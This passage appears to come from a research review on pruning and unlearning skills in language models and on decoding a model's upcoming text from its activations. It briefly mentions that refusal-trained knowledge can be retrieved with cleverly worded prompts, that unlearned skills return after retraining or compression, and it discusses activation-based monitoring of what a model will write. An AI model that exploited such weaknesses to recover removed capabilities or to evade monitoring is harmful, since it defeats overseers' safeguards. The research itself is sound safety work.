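Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared four options: zero, the neuron's average, values taken from a run on random input, and the neuron's most common value, which they call its peak. To find the peak, they sorted a neuron's activations into narrow bins and took the fullest one. They removed randomly chosen attention neurons from four models and averaged over three runs. These are the accuracies (in per cent) for two of them:

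| Replacement value | Mistral 7B, 50% removed | Mistral 7B, 90% removed | RoBERTa, 50% removed | RoBERTa, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 51.3 | 11.7 | 52.6 | 6.4 |
| Average | 49.7 | 10.8 | 51.1 | 10.5 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 9.5 | 48.7 | 11.2 |
| From random tokens | 26.1 | 7.4 | 24.8 | 7.6 |

The intact models scored 60.1% and 73.0%. Zeroing half of Mistral's attention neurons lowered its score by 12 points, and setting them to the peak lowered it by about 9, so roughly a quarter of the drop came from the choice of zero. But the peak did worse than zero in RoBERTa at 90%, and the three fixed values did about equally well in the vision transformer. Zero looks acceptable for ordinary selective pruning, which removes far fewer neurons, though it probably slightly overstates how much the model relied on the removed neurons.

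### Deleted or hidden

Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesised that pruning is more likely to eradicate a behaviour than methods that merely hide it. Training a chatbot to refuse a request, for example, leaves the knowledge in place, and people can often retrieve it with a cleverly worded prompt. Pruning destroys the weights attached to a neuron, but the skill may also depend on other weights that pruning leaves intact.

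The natural test of whether the skill is gone is to retrain the pruned model and see how quickly the skill returns. Pochinkov and Schoots did not do this, because retraining large language models is expensive. They also left open whether pruning code removes an understanding of programming or only the ability to handle text that looks like code.

In Pochinkov's experiments, performance sometimes rose again after further pruning, which gives some reason to doubt that the earlier steps had erased the skill. In 2023 he speculated that some neurons suppress coding, and that deleting them made the skill accessible again.

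He and Schoots had discussed tests of this kind in October 2023, in *Machine Unlearning Evaluations as Interpretability Benchmarks*. Their main proposal was to turn the idea of checking interpretability findings by deletion into a set of benchmarks, using the tests that the unlearning field already has. The post rates many of them for use on language models, including these:

| Test | What it measures | Rating |
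|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Performance on the forget and retain data | Always worth including |
| Relearning time | How much training brings the skill back | Reasonable, but can be expensive |
| Anamnesis index | Relearning time compared with that of a model retrained without the forget data | Too expensive |
| Activation distance | How far the model's outputs or activations have moved | Possibly good |
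| ZRF score | How closely outputs on the forget data resemble those of an untrained model | Apparently good |
| Membership inference | Whether an attacker can tell what was in the training data | Depends on the use |

Several of these measures can mislead if someone optimises for them. If a model takes much longer to relearn a skill than a model that never had it takes to learn it, the first model has probably learned to resist retraining. The post also suggested that measuring relearning after small changes would take fairly little compute, because one could train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. This makes it more regrettable that the selective-pruning experiments did not measure it. One reader objected that the standard tests delete random samples or a single class, so a method could pass them and still fail on data that an adversary had chosen.

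### Evidence from retraining and compression

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, also proposed unlearning as a testbed for interpretability and made such a comparison. They edited three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, retraining only part of the model each time. They compared two ways of choosing that part. One was to look for the components with the greatest effect on the final answer. The other was to find the feed-forward layers where the model looks up an athlete's sport, by checking where a simple classifier could suddenly read the sport from the activations.

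They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining restored up to 63% of the removed information when they had chosen components by their effect on the answer, but only about 20% when they had edited the lookup layers. The lookup edits also remained much more effective when the question became multiple choice. After the other edits, a classifier could still recover the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, so those edits had mostly changed how the model output the fact.

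Selective pruning chooses neurons by how active they are, without checking what they contribute to the answer or where the model gets its information, so it doesn't exactly follow either approach. The sports results show that two edits can look equally successful but differ greatly in how well they last, so accuracy after pruning isn't enough to tell whether the skill is gone.

Evidence from other methods mostly suggests that removed skills can return. Guo and colleagues list *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) among several studies in which a small amount of retraining restored unwanted knowledge or tendencies. Researchers have also found that compressing an unlearned model, which companies often do to make models cheaper to run, can restore much of what seemed to be gone. Pruning should be less vulnerable to compression, because compression can round away the small weight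 changes that many unlearning methods make but leaves a weight of zero at zero.

Retraining is an imperfect test, however. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, found that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, so a skill that appears to return may have been learned again from scratch. Guo and colleagues had a related problem when they changed the sport that a model associated with every basketball player at once. A model that relearns the correct sport for half of the players can reasonably guess the rest, so they rejected the retraining test for that task.

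Coding is even harder to test this way, because practice on some programs should help with others. A fair test would have to compare the pruned model with one that had never seen code, a comparison the 2023 post described as too expensive.

### Finding skills by their effects

Later work has found more sharply localised skills by measuring how a model performs without particular components. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Anna Bair and colleagues switched off random sets of attention heads, usually 1% to 5% of the total, and tested the model each time. They used the results of 100 to 400 such tests to estimate each head's contribution, with a regression that assumes only a few heads matter.

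Switching off the five mathematics heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of word problems by about 41 points, the collapse mentioned earlier, whereas switching off five random heads lowered it by about 6. Two of the mathematics heads accounted for most of the loss. This suggests that Pochinkov and Schoots got poor results from whole heads because of how they chose them, since a head can be essential to a skill without being unusually active. The results for code were less consistent, with scores on a programming benchmark falling by 12 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 49 in the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B. General ability fell by less than 4 points in every case.

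Bair and colleagues say that these heads are necessary but not sufficient for a skill. When they kept the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others, the model performed badly. They also had to exclude some "universal" heads. Switching off just one of those in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's scores by 81 points in mathematics and 63 in code, and badly damaged its general ability.

In their tests of hazardous knowledge, no method produced a large loss in Llama-3.1-8B on questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In two smaller Llama models, switching off a single attention head reduced scores to chance on both these questions and the general MMLU exam. The head seemed to help the models answer factual multiple-choice questions on any subject. Someone who had tested only the hazardous questions could have mistaken this for a loss of dangerous knowledge.

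Bair and colleagues say that larger models localise skills more strongly, which would fit Pochinkov's early results, but their figures are mixed. The Qwen model with 3 billion parameters lost 32 points in mathematics, the 7-billion model lost 61 and the 14-billion model lost 23.

A skill's location also seems to matter less for learning the skill than for performing it. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao trained only the modules associated with a given set of skills. This changed the weights more than training a random set of modules of the same size, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training all the modules worked best. If models can learn a skill about equally well in many places, deleting its current location may not stop them from relearning it.

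### Training models to be separable

Pochinkov suggested in 2023 that developers might train models to be more separable from the start, and the dropout proposal was one version of this. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this more directly by masking some of the updates during training, so that chosen data changes only chosen parts of the network. Developers could then put a dangerous skill in a known place and delete it later, instead of searching for it in a finished model. However, they have to identify the relevant data before or during training, while selective pruning works on models that already exist.

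Another option after unlearning is distillation, the subject of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), which means training a new model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The new model doesn't inherit the old one's weights, so any knowledge still hidden in them can't transfer directly. However, this loses the main practical advantage of selective pruning, which requires no training.

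## Reading what a model will write next from its activations

Next-token accuracy, which Pochinkov used to judge his pruned models, is a poor predictor of what a model would write over a whole page. People usually find out what it would write by sampling many outputs and reading them, which is slow and expensive. In his proposal for AI Safety Camp, Pochinkov suggested using the model's activations to predict the course, or trajectory, of its output before it starts writing.

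Pochinkov's example is a prompt with the title of a recipe and some ingredients. A small predictor takes the model's activations and gives a 99% chance that the next section will be a list of ingredients. For the section after that, it gives a 75% chance of cooking instructions, 15% of a story and 8% of a rating or review. To build such a predictor, he would have the model write many texts, use a language model to label each section with a theme, and train the predictor to predict the sequence of themes from the activations.

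This could make pruning easier to judge. Someone could run the predictor on the same prompts before and after pruning and compare the predicted themes. If pruning had removed only coding ability, the themes would include code less often, and those for recipes would stay the same.

Pochinkov also worried about goals that nobody could find by looking inside a model. He imagined a robot that encodes only the instruction to go north one mile every day. It would end up at the North Pole, although nothing in it represents the Pole.

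He later distinguished two kinds of steering. A model steers explicitly if it represents the longer-term state it is heading for, and it should then return to its course after a disturbance. A model steers implicitly if it only follows well-learned rules for getting from one step to the next, so a disturbance may send it somewhere else. But recovery alone can't show which kind a model is using, since the robot would still reach the Pole if it were pushed a mile to the east.

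### First attempts

The AI Safety Camp team first tested whether a text's genre can be identified from a model's activations. They averaged the activations of Mistral 7B Instruct over each chunk of text and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the genre. The best F1 scores were 98% on a text collection called CORE and 71% on texts that Mistral had written. F1 combines how many of the examples in a genre a probe finds with how often its predictions of that genre are right.

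However, probes on an untrained copy of Mistral came surprisingly close. The team also called them "much worse", so the size of the gap is unclear. As with the neuron overlaps in untrained models, shared vocabulary may explain much of this. The team concluded that the probes relied more on spurious correlations than on meaning.

Predicting future activations worked less well. The team took the activations from 100 tokens of text and tried to predict either the activation 20 tokens later or a summary of the activations in between. They used simple networks, transformers and fine-tuned language models, but the predictions were nearly the same for every input. This tends to happen when a predictor can't extract anything useful from its input, because predicting the average keeps its error low. Replacing the activations with sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning,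 did not solve the problem.

### Transplanting a paragraph break

A simpler method worked better. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 9B to write about one topic and then about another. The model treats the blank line between the two paragraphs as a single token, and they saved the activations at that token. They then gave a fresh copy of the model a prompt containing only a blank line, replaced the activations in every layer there with the saved ones, and let it write.

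The team used 20 pairs of topics and 50 texts for each pair. They turned the results into sentence embeddings and measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) to the original second paragraph:

| What the fresh copy received | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| Only the blank line | 0.973 |
| The first token of the paragraph | 0.616 |
| The first two tokens | 0.303 |
| The transplanted activations | 0.214 |

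The comparisons with revealed tokens are necessary because the transplant includes the last layer, which largely determines the next token. The transplant still did better than revealing two tokens, and the team reported a p-value far below 0.001. The p-value overstates the certainty because the 1,000 texts came from only 20 prompts, with little randomness in the sampling.

The first two tokens also reveal a lot about a paragraph that opens by naming its topic. In informal trials with more complex topics, the transplant often carried over only part of the topic. A paragraph about alternative energy storage became one about alternative energy sources. Another about recent findings in astrophysics became one about recent advances in artificial intelligence, so only the recency carried over.

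### Two ParaScopes

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on more natural documents. They define a Residual Stream Decoder as any method that reconstructs future text from present activations better than chance, and a ParaScope as one aimed at the next paragraph. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, write documents from up to a million prompts that each gave a title, some topics and a length.

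The Continuation ParaScope is the transplant from the previous study, with up to 128 tokens of new text. It needs no training. The other method, the TAE ParaScope, uses a text autoencoder, a pair of models that compresses a passage into a vector and turns the vector back into nearly the same passage. The autoencoder is Meta's SONAR, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers. The method works like this:

1. Record what the attention and feed-forward layers in the last 12 blocks add to the residual stream at the paragraph break.
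2. Rescale each number by its usual mean and spread.
3. Apply a linear map, trained on 100,000 examples, to predict the SONAR vector of the next paragraph.
4. Use SONAR's decoder to turn that vector into text.

As a baseline, the team gave the model a blank prompt plus the first k tokens of the true paragraph, which they call cheat-k. They also had the model rewrite the paragraph given the whole preceding document. Besides comparing embeddings, they had GPT-4o-mini grade the results for subject and detail. One figure in the table, the subject score for five revealed tokens, comes from Pochinkov's earlier forum post.

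| Method | Cosine similarity | Related subject or closer | At least basic shared details | Details with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | not given | not given |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Five revealed tokens | 0.50 | 55% | 55% | 17% |
| TAE ParaScope | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Full regeneration | 0.82 | 99% | not given | 79% |

Both methods clearly beat the blank prompt, and the team describes them as roughly equivalent to seeing five tokens ahead. The linear map was much better at finding the subject, while the transplant more often recovered specific details. The threshold for matching the subject is generous, though, since history counts as a match for archaeology. The grades also look noisy, because revealing ten tokens scored 51% on subject, slightly less than revealing five.

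The sample outputs show this difference. For a closing paragraph about migraine triggers, the linear map produced repetitive advice about migraines, while the transplant produced fluent advice about sleep. For a paragraph about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, the linear map described a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, while the transplant produced a conference report with blanks for the date, place and field.

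The team also trained a linear map to predict an outline of the entire document from the activations at the end of the prompt. About 61% of the predicted outlines had at least a vaguely similar subject and 54% had a related one, but only 24% shared even minimal details. Matching the subject shows little, since the prompt had already given the title and topics. In one case, the correct outline was about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, but the predicted one was about small dinosaurs.

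### How early the information appears

How far in advance a decoder can detect a topic matters for monitoring. To measure this, Pochinkov and colleagues again used Gemma-2-9B and 20 pairs of topics, and transplanted activations from each token near the paragraph break. They generated 64 continuations per position and compared them with the second paragraph. The average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

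The next topic became readable from the activations almost exactly when the model was about to start writing about it. The team calls this "myopic" behaviour. But the method might miss earlier information, because a model that receives activations from the middle of a sentence tends to continue that sentence. A plan for the next paragraph could be present in the activations without affecting the first hundred or so tokens of output.

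In a further test, the team replaced other tokens near the boundary with a paragraph break. When the break came five tokens early, the similarity was 0.45, well above the usual level before the break. This suggests that the break itself can prompt the model to bring up the next topic, although the effect varied a lot between texts. The figures are also rough, since the similarity at the original break was 0.62 in this test and 0.48 in the other, even though the replacement changes nothing there.

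A monitor based on this method would give about a paragraph's notice, and only of the general subject. That might be enough to stop a model before it writes something dangerous, but it would be simpler to let the model write the paragraph and check it before releasing it. The check would use the actual text instead of a guess that often gets the details wrong. Decoding would be more useful if it took much less computation than writing the paragraph, or if it could reveal an intention that doesn't show in the text. These experiments tested neither possibility.

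The team also tried to find which layers hold information about the upcoming text, again using Gemma-2-9B, according to Pochinkov's forum post. They took the activations at the break before a paragraph on kidney disease and before one on monster trucks, and combined the lower layers of one with the upper layers of the other. The first 25 of 42 layers made little difference, layers 25 to 35 made the most, and the last layer added a jump that probably came from determining the first word. The test used only one pair of topics, so it only suggests where the information might be.

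### Whether this is planning

*ParaScopes* defines planning loosely. A model plans at the scale of a paragraph if someone can decode information about the paragraph before the model writes it, so even keeping track of the subject counts as planning. Pochinkov thought the results fitted implicit steering better than explicit steering, and he called the evidence for explicit planning in the small Llama model weak.

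The definition creates a problem for the main comparison. If an article is about migraines, its next paragraph will probably be about migraines too, so a decoder can score well by recovering the document's subject and guessing from there. The blank baselines don't have that information, which makes them too easy to beat. The linear map also has around 75 million weights, easily enough to learn which kinds of paragraph usually follow which kinds of text.

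A fairer baseline would be given the preceding text but not the activations. In a later experiment roughly like this, a small model given only the prompt, as a SONAR vector, predicted the same Llama model's paragraphs with an average similarity of 0.53. That score can't be compared with the 0.55 above because it measures similarity between SONAR vectors. Still, much of what the model will write is evidently predictable without looking inside it.

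The topic-switch test partly answers the objection. The activations at the break between paragraphs indicated that the next paragraph would be about Mayan architecture, although the previous one, about blockchain, gave no clue to this. The activations at the break therefore hold more than a summary of the previous paragraph. But the prompt had named both topics, and attention layers can retrieve the second one from the prompt when it is needed, so the test doesn't show that the model had worked out what to write. A harder test would let the model choose the second topic itself.

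A model may not use the information that someone can decode from its activations. A transplant shows that the activations can steer a model that has no other context. In the original document, the model can still look back at the prompt, so it may not depend on those activations.

Pochinkov's transplant resembles one in *Future Lens* (2023), an earlier study of single tokens. Pal, Sun and colleagues moved one hidden state (the residual stream at one layer and token) from the open model GPT-J-6B into an unrelated prompt. Using a prompt trained for the purpose, they predicted the token after the next one with over 48% accuracy, compared with 20% for a baseline that used only pairs of adjacent tokens. They tested only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the task easier.

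The best-known evidence of planning comes from poetry. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a next line ending in "rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". When the researchers activated features for a chosen word in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, because changing the supposed plan changed both the last word and the words leading up to it.

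Many open models don't seem to work this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families on rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme, which changed the rhyme about two-thirds of the time in Gemma-3-27B but almost never in the other models. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the size Pochinkov's team used, replacing activations at the line break worked 0% of the time, while replacing them at the last word of the first line worked 87% of the time. That model was getting the rhyme from the earlier word, much as it could get a topic from the prompt.

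Ma and Rui used only five pairs of poems for these interventions, and planning a rhyme may not be typical of planning in general. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering at the line break also worked in Gemma 2 9B, the model from Pochinkov's timing test. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that altering rhyme features changed the rhyme in the larger Qwen-3 models, those with 8 to 14 billion parameters. But the models did not seem to fit the earlier words to the planned ending. When given the altered beginning of the line without further steering, they returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

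Ma and Rui found that, on ordinary text, linear probes predicted the exact token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. This is compatible with the ParaScope results, since a model's activations may encode a paragraph's subject without encoding its exact words. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trained probes to predict other broad properties of a whole answer, such as its length, from the activations for the prompt.

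### Translating activations into words

ParaScopes produce a guess at the next paragraph, but an investigator may have a more specific question. LatentQA (2024) trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider mix of tasks, including predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. In one test, on models that hinted at a secret word but never said it, the trained model named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

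Oracles have the same weakness as ParaScopes. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, without extracting anything about what the model is computing. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call this text inversion in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, and they made it harder with new training questions. A language model split another model's written reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the first part's activations.

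They also trained oracles to predict the studied model's own text, as *ParaScopes* had done, instead of text from ordinary web pages. This helped only a little. The new questions helped more, and all the changes together raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.

In one of their tests, the original oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Given the activations of the last 50 tokens, it scored 2.1 out of 5, better than a model that had read the full text. This is better evidence that activations can add something to the text than *ParaScopes* provides, because that paper has no such comparison. With only the last token's activations, the oracle's score fell to 1.3, so reading the activations at a single paragraph break may miss information that the model has spread over many tokens.

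The answers are still unreliable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the free-text answers from one set of oracles were too generic to check. Bauer and colleagues improved reliability by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least 80% of the samples agreed. This raised accuracy on the secret-word task from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of cases still had an answer. Training still includes prediction. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a quarter of the oracle's training mix consisted of predicting the studied model's responses or its next step of reasoning.

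In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do without questions with known answers. They train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The first model gets a high reward if its description allows an accurate reconstruction, whereas Pochinkov's linear map is trained to predict the future text, whether or not the model had represented it.

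They tried this on the carrot poem with Claude Opus 4.6, and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit and related words in the description to fit a mouse, then converted the difference between the two versions into a change to the activations. The model then wrote a rhyme that fit the new theme about half the time. The descriptions contain some false details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty, so the researchers rely more on recurring themes than on single claims.
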